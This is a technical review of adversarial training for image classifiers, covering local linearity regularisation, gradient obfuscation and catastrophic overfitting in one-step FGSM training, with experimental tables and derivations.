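A network can achieve a low loss on the adversarial examples it sees in training either by lowering the loss over the whole ball or by bending the loss surface so that a short attack misses the points where the loss is high. Training with one or two attack steps evidently still allowed the second. These networks had jagged loss surfaces, and the perturbations that an attack found on a network trained with two steps looked like random noise, which Qin and colleagues regard as a common sign of gradient obfuscation.

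The networks in the table form only two clusters, so the table does not show that a somewhat lower γ brings somewhat higher robust accuracy. But it suggests that penalizing γ directly might make short attacks usable in training.

### The LLR objective

LLR trains the network to minimise the average over the training images of

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |g·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is furthest off, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. These penalties are the two terms of the bound.

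For each batch, the inner search starts from a random perturbation in the ball. It takes a few gradient steps that increase the error of the linear prediction, projecting back into the ball after each step. Adversarial training searches for the point with the highest loss, whereas LLR searches for the point where the linear prediction has the largest error. Qin and colleagues used softplus units instead of ReLU because the method needs a smooth loss. They also increased the perturbation budget slowly from zero over the first epochs.

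It may seem that γ cannot be enough without the last term, since a steep but perfectly straight loss has γ = 0 and is easy to attack. For the usual loss, though, slope and curvature are connected. In a linear classifier with two classes, let p be the probability of the wrong class, and suppose a perturbation reduces the correct class's lead by Δ. The first-order rise in loss is pΔ and the second-order rise is ½p(1 − p)Δ². If the second-order expansion is exact, the second-order rise is the error of the linear prediction, so it is at most γ. Then

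(pΔ)² = [2p / (1 − p)] · ½p(1 − p)Δ² ≤ 2γ / (1 − p),

because p is at most 1. Qin and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for networks with any number of classes:

|g·δ| ≤ √(2γ / p_y),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The proof uses a quadratic approximation that treats the class scores as linear near the image and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss function. Any error in that approximation has to be added to γ.

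The square root makes this a rather loose limit. With p_y = 0.9, a γ of 0.1 allows a first-order rise of 0.47, and lowering the limit to 0.047 requires a γ of 0.001. The limit is also of little use when the network confidently misclassifies an image, so that p_y is close to zero, because the loss is then almost linear in the lead and can be steep with hardly any curvature.

With μ = 0, so that only γ was penalised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Multi-Targeted attack was 49.38%, compared with 51.13% for the full objective. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy under a strong untargeted attack was 41.3% with the γ penalty alone and 47.0% with the full objective. Penalising γ alone therefore provides most of the robustness, but the first-order penalty adds to it, especially on ImageNet.

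### Accuracy and training time

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. All four networks below are WideResNet-40×8 with softplus units, and the budget is 8/255. The last column is the difference between the weakest and strongest attacks in the table.

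| Training | No attack | FGSM, 20 steps | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% | 8.15 |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% | 3.90 |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% | 2.50 |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% | 3.63 |

LLR's 52.81% accuracy was close to the best result of the time, the 52.58% that a published TRADES network of a different size achieved under the same attack.

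The ImageNet results at the smaller budget were more striking. These networks are ResNet-152, and the accuracies come from the first 1,000 test images.

| Budget | Training | PGD steps | No attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

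At 4/255, LLR had 7.3 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, it had no advantage in robust accuracy and was 12.9 points less accurate on clean images. Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large a perturbation, because some of their attacked images showed faint parts of other objects.

The significance of LLR's fivefold speed-up depends on whether adversarial training needs 30 steps on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it needed only four, and LLR's best CIFAR-10 network used 15. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, adversarially trained an ImageNet network with three-step PGD, starting from a normally trained one, and it kept 56.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The architecture and training recipe were different, so this doesn't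 show that three steps would have been enough in 2019. But it does mean the fivefold figure should not be read as a general advantage of LLR over adversarial training.

LLR's advantage is clearest when both methods use the same number of steps. With two steps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training had 0% accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack, while LLR (using the γ penalty alone) had 44.50%. The two-step LLR network had γ values similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. With only one step, LLR's accuracy was 1.6%.

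### Two opposite reasons for a larger distance

A defence can increase the distance at which an attack succeeds by making the loss flatter, so that an attacker has to go further, or by making it so curved that the attack no longer finds the nearby adversarial examples. Only the first increases the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, but a larger measured distance is usually taken to mean that the model has become harder to fool.

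Suppose two networks each have a loss of 0.2 at an image. The label changes when the loss reaches 0.7, and the attacker can move left or right along a line. In the first network, the loss rises to the right in a straight line with a slope of 0.5, reaching 0.7 at a distance of 1, and falls towards zero on the left. The second network has the same loss on the right, but on the left it dips briefly and then rises steeply, reaching 0.7 at a distance of 0.3.

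An attack that follows the gradient goes right in both cases and finds a distance of 1, which is correct for the first network but more than three times the true distance for the second. Suppose an earlier version of the model had a true minimum distance of 0.5, and the same attack had found it. An evaluator would then report that both networks had doubled the distance, although the second had become easier to fool. Within a distance of 0.3, γ is zero for the first network. It is at least 0.65 for the second, because the gradient predicts a loss of 0.05 at the point on the left where the loss is actually 0.7.

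A stronger attack can reveal the difference even if γ isn't measured. Extra steps and random restarts help little when the loss is nearly linear, but when it is strongly curved they may find much closer adversarial examples, as a restart on the left would in the second network. A large drop in accuracy from a weak attack to a strong one therefore suggests that the weak attack was failing.

Qin and colleagues made this comparison on the smaller WideResNet-28×8. LLR's accuracy fell by 2.18 points, from 53.32% under a weaker untargeted attack to 51.14% under the strongest Multi-Targeted attack. Adversarial training's accuracy fell by 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. Testing with only the weaker attack would therefore have put adversarial training ahead. They suggest that even standard adversarial training may involve some gradient obfuscation.

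In the WideResNet-40×8 table, adversarial training loses 2.7 points between the two untargeted attacks and another 5.5 when the attack tries every wrong class in turn. The strong untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, which may not be the easiest to reach, even if every class score is perfectly linear. Some of the 5.5-point drop may therefore reflect a poor choice of target and have little to do with curvature.

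The gap between attacks can also fail to reveal a problem. If both attacks depend on the gradient, they may miss the same adversarial examples, as PGD did on the MNIST networks however many steps it took. In that case, a gradient-free attack is a more useful comparison. Both attacks may also be too strong. The CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy under both the untargeted attack and Multi-Targeted, even though their losses were very curved. The weaker attack has to be weak enough to fail when the loss is curved. For example, one of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet networks, trained on FGSM examples, had 52% accuracy under FGSM at one point in training but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

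A fragile model can also have a small gap between its accuracies under the two attacks. The one-step LLR network was 1.8% accurate under the untargeted attack and 1.6% under Multi-Targeted. Of the four larger networks, TRADES lost the least accuracy between the two attacks, but LLR was more accurate under the strongest attack. The gap is useful for checking the attack, but models have to be ranked by their accuracy under the strongest attack available.

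### Does linearity predict robust accuracy?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured linearity in three versions of a Swin Transformer, an image network built on attention layers. One was trained normally, one with the three-step adversarial training already mentioned, and one only on clean images, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at those images.

Their linearity error takes two random points in the ball, compares the loss at a point on the line between them with the value linear interpolation would give, and squares the difference. ELLE, a training method that *SORA* (2026) describes, uses the same quantity as a penalty. Unlike γ, it is an average over random points, so it can miss a rare direction in which the loss is far from linear. The table also gives the average size of the largest curvature at the clean image. The perturbation budget is 4/255.

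| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Linearity error | Curvature at the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁶ |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |

Ranking by linearity error gives the same order as ranking by robust accuracy. The errors vary so much between images that their standard deviations exceed their means, but averaging their logarithms gives the same order.

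At the clean images, the two robust networks have nearly the same curvature and the same average gradient length of 0.31. But along the path of an attack, both grow faster in the gradient-penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. This is a good reason to measure linearity across the ball, as γ does, rather than rely on the Hessian at the image.

These networks also bear on a question CURE left open, which is whether lower curvature or a smaller gradient made it robust. One reason to credit curvature was that earlier penalties on the gradient alone had not worked well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of that failure to ReLU. With the gradient penalty, a ResNet-50 kept 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLU units and 30.00% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU. A gradient penalty can thus come close to adversarial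 training without any explicit penalty on curvature. But the penalised Swin network also ended up nearly linear, so the effects of a small gradient and low curvature remain hard to separate.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared normal and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by measuring the curvature of the boundary between classes. Unlike the curvature of the loss, the boundary's curvature does not fall merely because a network becomes more confident. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images in ℓ2 and made it flatter. The boundary's distance and curvature both depended more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy on clean images.

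It is easy to tell a robust network from a normally trained one, but a useful predictor would also have to rank robust networks against each other. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tried this with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Durgule adversarially trained one copy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.2, the first was 8.35% accurate and the second 68.24%. Yet their average losses at the end of a 20-step attack were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, and Durgule concludes that a smooth rise in loss does not identify the more robust model.

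Those losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The accuracies at that budget were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are unsurprising, and the comparison is less damaging than it looks. It still shows that the shape of the loss inside one ball does not reliably predict accuracy in a larger one.

Durgule's other measurement, which is harder to explain away, is the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive attack steps. It is 1 when the direction stays the same. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the second was slightly more robust at the budget in question. A stable gradient direction is therefore not necessary for robustness. But cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length. Where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient can reverse direction while the loss stays very close to its linear prediction,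 so γ could be small for both networks.

Researchers continue to use linearity as a training goal. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) proposes that any fraction of a perturbation should produce the same fraction of the full change in the network's output, and derives that the second-order term then vanishes. A steep linear function also meets this condition, so the method needs something else to keep the total change small.

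Too little curvature may also hurt robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could set. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this maximum was between about 4 and 10, and fell on either side. They think activations with less curvature limit what the network can express. The softplus that Qin and colleagues used has a maximum second derivative of 0.25, far below this range.

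Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting. They measured the Hessian with respect to the weights, so their result does not show how linear the loss was around each image. The activation's curvature alone does not determine that, because a sharper softplus is the ordinary softplus with its input multiplied by a constant and its output divided by the same constant, and a network can learn this rescaling through its weights.

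## Why one-step training collapses under ℓ∞ more than under ℓ2

PGD training needs several gradient computations for every batch of images, and researchers have long tried to use only one. The simplest way is to train on FGSM examples. Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in 2020 that a network trained this way resists both FGSM and PGD early in training, but its accuracy under PGD can then drop to almost zero, usually within a single epoch. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises above its accuracy on clean images. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

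Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

### One corner of the cube

The corner of the ℓ∞ cube that FGSM picks is the worst case only if the loss is linear over the whole cube. A curved loss can be low at that corner and high elsewhere, so a network can withstand FGSM but remain vulnerable to other perturbations in the cube. This was also possible for the networks Qin and colleagues trained with one or two attack steps.

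Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step that an attacker takes. Suppose that the loss along this line is 0.2 + 0.4t for a healthy network and 0.1 + 12t(1 − t) for a collapsed one. At the corner, where t = 1, the healthy network's loss is 0.6 and it still classifies the image correctly. The collapsed network's loss there is only 0.1, so the training loss appears to have improved. Halfway along the line, however, its loss is 3.1, and PGD, which takes small steps, stops there and succeeds. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at the image would give the collapsed network a loss of 12.1 at the corner instead of 0.1.

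Real networks behave somewhat like this. *SORA* reports the accuracy of a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, under FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but high again at 6/255. The pattern reversed for steps against the gradient, with accuracy high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist particular step lengths.

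### Two penalties on curvature

If curvature is what lets the network escape, penalising it should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed such a penalty, GradAlign, in 2020. It adds to the training loss

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ],

where η is random noise from the ℓ∞ ball and λ is a weight. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, even if their lengths differ. That suits FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. But training on a function of gradients means differentiating them again, which is slow.

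ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by using only loss values. It penalises the linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. For random points a and b in the ball and a point c = (1 − α)a + αb between them, the penalty is

λ · [ L(c) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b) ]².

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reproduces results from a benchmark in which Pan and Yao trained models with many fast methods under the same setup. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

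| Training | Time relative to FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| ELLE | 1.47 | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| GradAlign | 2.81 | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| PGD | 3.48 | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 3.52 | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

The benchmark tests the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its accuracy under PGD on validation images, so FGSM's 37.28% is not the accuracy of a collapsed network. GradAlign adds more than 10 points but takes nearly three times as long as FGSM, which loses most of the time saved over PGD training.

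ELLE's average hides a failure, since two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this mean and spread. Its average under 50-step PGD was 47.19%, almost 15 points higher than under AutoAttack, so PGD missed much of the problem. ELLE's random sampling may have missed the curvature responsible.

GradAlign does not always prevent collapse at larger budgets either. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with GradAlign at 16/255, and all three runs ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD. At the same budget, Mehouachi and Jabari's larger network, a WideResNet-28×10, kept 26.24% accuracy under PGD with GradAlign. The training schedules also differed, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

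Both penalties are based on the idea that loss of linearity causes collapse. In one sense it must be involved, because if the loss were exactly linear, FGSM and PGD would find the same worst case and accuracy against the two attacks could not differ. But neither penalty addresses what makes the loss nonlinear in the first place.

### From the ℓ2 step to the ℓ∞ step

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28×10 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks, once with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and once with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. The ℓ∞ network collapsed under 50-step PGD, and the length of its input gradient grew sharply as it collapsed. The ℓ2 network, which they attacked in ℓ2 at its own budget, did not collapse or show this gradient growth.

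To study what happens in between, they used the best first-order step for any p from 2 upwards. This is the step from the DeepFool formula, scaled to an ℓp size of ε, with entries

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖q )^(q−1).

As p grows from 2, the step moves from the normalised gradient towards FGSM. For the gradient (3, −4), the step is (0.80ε, −0.88ε) at p = 4 and (0.97ε, −0.98ε) at p = 32. A large p changes every pixel by nearly the same amount, including pixels where the gradient is tiny and its sign could easily flip.

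They then asked when a single step is good enough. Suppose that the loss is convex over the ℓ2 ball, which their plots suggest is roughly true after a few epochs. Its maximum then lies on the surface of the ball, at a perturbation δ* that points along the gradient measured at x + δ*:

δ* = ε · ∇L(x + δ*) / ‖∇L(x + δ*)‖₂.

The right-hand side is a recipe for improving a guess. Starting from δ = 0, the first application gives the ordinary one-step ℓ2 attack, and repeated applications converge to δ* if

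K = 2ε‖H‖ / ‖g‖₂ < 1,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in the ball. K is small when the gradient changes little across the ball compared with its own length. From a bound in their supplement, it follows that the first step ends within εK/(2 − K) of δ*. At K = 0.5 that is a third of the budget, and at K = 0.1 about a twentieth. GradAlign reduces the change in the gradient's direction and so improves the first step.

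K does not yet distinguish the norms. For that, Mehouachi and Jabari borrowed the participation ratio, which physicists use to count how many places an electron effectively occupies. Their version for a gradient is

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )².

It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and d if all entries have the same size. It also fixes the angle θ between the ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient, and the ℓ∞ step, which follows its signs:

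cos θ = √(PR₁ / d).

If 100 of the 3072 colour values share almost all of the gradient equally, PR₁ is about 100 and θ is about 80°. Most of FGSM's perturbation then falls on colour values where the gradient is close to zero. In Mehouachi and Jabari's training runs, PR₁ dropped sharply when collapse began. They concluded that collapse occurs when concentrated gradients combine with a demanding ℓ∞ budget.

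### Length or norm?

The two budgets in the opening contrast differ greatly in size. An ℓ∞ step of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 is 0.13, about one-fourteenth as long and only a quarter of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A linear approximation gets worse with distance, so the ℓ2 network may have avoided collapse because its steps were short.

Mehouachi and Jabari did other runs on the same network and dataset, which allow a rough check. They note that a step with ℓp budget ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives the lengths in this table.

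| One-step training | Greatest ℓ2 length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 32/255 | 0.13 | Stable |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 0.43 | Stable |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.87 | Stable |
| p = 16, 8/255 | 1.05 | Stable |
| p = 32, 8/255 | 1.35 | Collapses later |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | Collapses |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 2.61 | Collapses |

Sorting the rows by step length alone puts them all in the right order. FGSM training kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255, so ℓ∞ training is also stable when the step is short enough. The experiments lowered p at a fixed ε, which both changed the norm and shortened the step.

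A short calculation, which Mehouachi and Jabari do not make, separates the two influences. A step of Euclidean length r at an angle θ to the gradient raises the first-order prediction by ‖g‖₂ r cos θ. Curvature of at most ν can add an error of at most νr²/2. The error relative to the prediction is therefore at most

νr / ( 2‖g‖₂ cos θ ).

For the same network, going from their ℓ2 budget to their ℓ∞ budget multiplies r by 14. The change of norm contributes a factor of 1/cos θ. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, cos θ is about 0.80 and that factor is only 1.25. To matter as much as length does here, the gradient would have to be so concentrated that PR₁ was about 16 out of 3072. Gradients may well become very concentrated during a collapse, but beforehand most of the difference between the two runs probably comes from length. (The ℓ∞ curvature bound derived for CURE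 has the same two ingredients.)

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own remedy fits this reading. They started each FGSM step at a random point in the cube and clipped the result back into it. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, clipping leaves a perturbation about 18% shorter than plain FGSM's. In one of Mehouachi and Jabari's tables, this method kept 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and collapsed at 12/255. Another of their tables reports 0.00% under PGD at 8/255 and a different clean accuracy, so the two tables must describe different networks. The method is evidently close to collapse at 8/255.

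But perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse. N-FGSM, a later method by de Jorge and colleagues, starts from noise of up to twice the budget and does not clip the result. Its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, and its gradient step is the same length. It still kept 41.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.50% at 16/255, where plain FGSM had 0.00%. A long step seems to cause collapse mainly when the network can predict where it will end.

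One-step ℓ2 training at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 1.74 would test the effect of the norm more directly, but Mehouachi and Jabari report no ℓ2 run above 32/255. Those runs would still be hard to interpret, because an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, and the network may fail to become robust for that reason alone. Until someone separates the two effects, we can conclude only that ℓ∞ training collapses more readily at the budgets Mehouachi and Jabari chose.

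### Choosing p for each image

No fixed p worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, values of 2 or 4 were stable but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD, and on CIFAR-100 training collapsed from p = 16 upwards. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image. They pick a small fraction β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and aim to reduce the angle between the step and the gradient from θ to (1 − β)θ. To first order, this requires

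q = 1 + [ cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ] / ΔH.

Here ΔH is the entropy gap, another measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. If ρᵢ is entry i's share of ‖g‖₁, the gap is the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ over all entries minus the Shannon entropy −Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ. It is zero when all shares are equal. With θ = 60°, β = 0.02 and ΔH = 1, the formula gives q ≈ 1.036 and p ≈ 29.

In the Pan and Yao benchmark, replacing the FGSM step with this one raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.28% to 46.77%, and training took 2% longer. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy starting point and a consistency term, both of which the strongest one-step methods share. The consistency term penalises differences between the class scores at the starting point and at the attacked image. With these additions, accuracy rose to 49.62%, within half a point of the best one-step methods,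 and training took 1.42 times as long as with FGSM.

They also ran a control with the same two ingredients and the ordinary FGSM step. It collapsed in one of three runs and reached 49.34% accuracy under attack in the other two, so the adaptive step made training more reliable but barely more accurate under attack. The adaptive step also raised accuracy on clean images by about 3 points.

This control comes closer to isolating the norm, but the adaptive step is also shorter than FGSM's, by at least 24% in Euclidean length at p = 29. A fairer control would shrink the FGSM step by the same amount. The method still collapsed on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04 and neither of the extra ingredients, late in training and after the checkpoint that the benchmark had selected. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β there.

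On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM training ended with 0.08% accuracy under PGD, compared with 19.79% for the adaptive step and 17.12% for N-FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that noise works for a related reason. They prove that adding noise to a gradient usually raises PR₁ if the noise is larger than enough of the gradient's small entries. However, they note that N-FGSM adds noise to the image rather than the gradient.

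### Attacks get shorter when training collapses

Five years earlier, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, had also connected ℓ2 length with collapse, but they measured the length of multi-step attacks on the network and not of the training step. Their attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method from convex optimisation. At each step it moves part of the way towards the corner that FGSM would choose from the current point:

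δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(g).

It never leaves the cube, so it needs no projection. The final perturbation is a weighted average of the corners chosen along the way. If every step chooses the same corner, the average is that corner and has the greatest possible length, ε√d. If the signs change, the corners partly cancel. For a K-step attack with weights α₀, …, α_{K−1}, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that

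‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d) = √( 1 − 2 Σ αₗαⱼ(1 − cos βₗⱼ) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of steps and βₗⱼ is the angle between their sign vectors. In a two-step attack with equal weights, the ratio is √(1 − f) when a fraction f of the signs flips. It is 0.89 if a fifth of the signs flip and 0.71 if half do.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20-step attacks on PGD-trained networks were nearly as long as possible for all three architectures tested, while attacks on normally trained networks were shorter. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also trained a network with FGSM for 30 epochs. Its robustness peaked around epoch 15 and collapsed around epoch 23, and the attacks got shorter as robust accuracy fell. When they trained on ten-step Frank-Wolfe attacks instead, the attacks stayed long throughout.

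Even a two-step attack became shorter at the collapse, although it fooled the network on only 16% of images. The drop in length therefore revealed a problem that the success rate alone would have understated. The length of a PGD perturbation can't be used this way, because with a large enough step size PGD ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball whatever the loss looks like.

An attack gets shorter only because the gradient's signs already vary along its path, and the formula does not explain why they began to vary. The attack's length also does not reflect curvature that changes the gradient's size but not its signs. It is still a useful warning that takes little compute to measure, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use it to decide how many attack steps to take during training. They add two steps when the average length falls below a threshold and halve the number when it is above.

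### A label hidden in the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues offer a different account of how the bending begins. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, which may therefore contain a trace of that label. A network that learns to detect this trace can classify FGSM examples without resisting the attack. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to it rather than to the rest of the image.

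The experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, using FGSM with a random start. One remedy penalises perturbations that resemble the average for their class, to make the supposed pattern in each class's perturbations harder to learn. Another is based on the observation that collapsed networks have a few weights far from their layer's average. It penalises these outliers in the convolutional layers, steeply once they exceed a threshold. The table gives accuracies at the end of training.

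| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 14.76% |
| With penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on the squared size of all the weights did not. After a network had collapsed, one epoch of training on clean images meant it could become robust again, though collapse tended to recur.

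On this account, the network loses local linearity because it learns to infer the label from the perturbation. Its loss is then low at the corner of the ℓ∞ ball that FGSM chooses but need not be low elsewhere. PGD training makes this shortcut harder to learn because its perturbations vary more in direction.

The evidence for an actual trigger is indirect. In collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, whereas perturbations that carried a clear mark of the class would be expected to separate. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation. The first penalty may also have worked simply because pushing perturbations away from their class average makes them more varied. N-FGSM prevents collapse by adding variety without reference to classes.

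### Weights that drift

Pan looked for the cause in the weights. Every 100 batches during FGSM training at 8/255, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, which changes more slowly. Between two successive checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

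Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value along the line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concluded that nothing in the training loss keeps the weights in the robust region, so they drift out of it under the random noise of training.

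As the network lost local linearity, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD fell only afterwards. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, although a ten-step attack destroyed it. The drift therefore begins before the loss of linearity and causes the collapse through it. Images on which the correct class had the smallest lead tended to fail first, and the order was partly the same in an independently trained network.

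To prevent collapse, Pan checks PGD accuracy on validation images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy drops too far. Pan applied this to a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the class scores on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without these resets, and none did with them. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above that PGD method, with roughly half the compute.

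The same reset fails for plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting persistently in one direction and eventually moving the average too. This weakens the theory, which assumes a drift with no preferred direction, because most of the measurements came from plain FGSM training. A persistent direction suggests that something pulls the weights that way, possibly Zhao and colleagues' shortcut. In their runs, accuracy on FGSM examples rose from 34.31% at the best checkpoint to 76.62% at the end, which must have lowered the training loss considerably. Pan's flat path covers only about three epochs around the collapse, so the loss could stay flat while the network leaves the robust region and fall later, as the network gets better at the shortcut. However, the budgets were different, and nobody has yet made both measurements on one run.

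### Second-order methods

Two recent methods use second-order information without computing a Hessian over the pixels. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack and change the loss. The usual loss is convex in the class scores f(x), and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds ½. For any perturbation δ, therefore,

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δf · ∇_f L + ¼‖Δf‖²,

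where Δf = f(x + δ) − f(x) and ∇_f L is the gradient with respect to the scores at the clean image. They train on the right-hand side at first and shift gradually to the ordinary adversarial loss.

The bound is stricter than the loss it replaces. Suppose an attack moves the scores for two classes from 2 and −2 to 0 and 0. The ordinary loss at the attacked image is 0.69, but the bound is 2.09, mostly because of the last term. Training on the bound therefore discourages large changes in the scores even while the label is still correct. You and Lee report that it makes existing fast methods more robust, which they attribute to a smoother loss. In their account, one-step attacks explore too little of the ball, and better training restores linearity. The inequality holds for every δ, but training applies it only to the δ that the one-step attack finds, and the bound at that point does not show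 whether the loss is high elsewhere in the ball.

*SORA* adapts the attack instead. Along the FGSM direction s = sign(g), a quadratic loss changes by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·sᵀHs for a step of size α. If the curvature sᵀHs is negative, the loss rises, peaks and falls again, as in the collapsed network's loss of 0.1 + 12t(1 − t), and the best step ends at the peak. To locate the peak, the method compares the slope along s at the attacked image with the slope at the start. If v is the ratio of the two, the step size is

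α* = α₀ / (1 − v),

with α₀ = 0.02 and an upper limit of twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, the method uses the greatest step of 16/255 if the slope keeps more than about 68% of its value. If the slope has reversed to −1 times its value, the step shrinks to about 2.6/255. Both gradients are by-products of training, so the method costs almost nothing extra. It takes v from a running average over earlier batches, adds a random start, and draws the step for each colour value at random between 0 and α*.

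The cosine between the same two gradients is also an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. *SORA* treats the curvature as the immediate cause of collapse and a fixed step length as the condition that allows it to develop.

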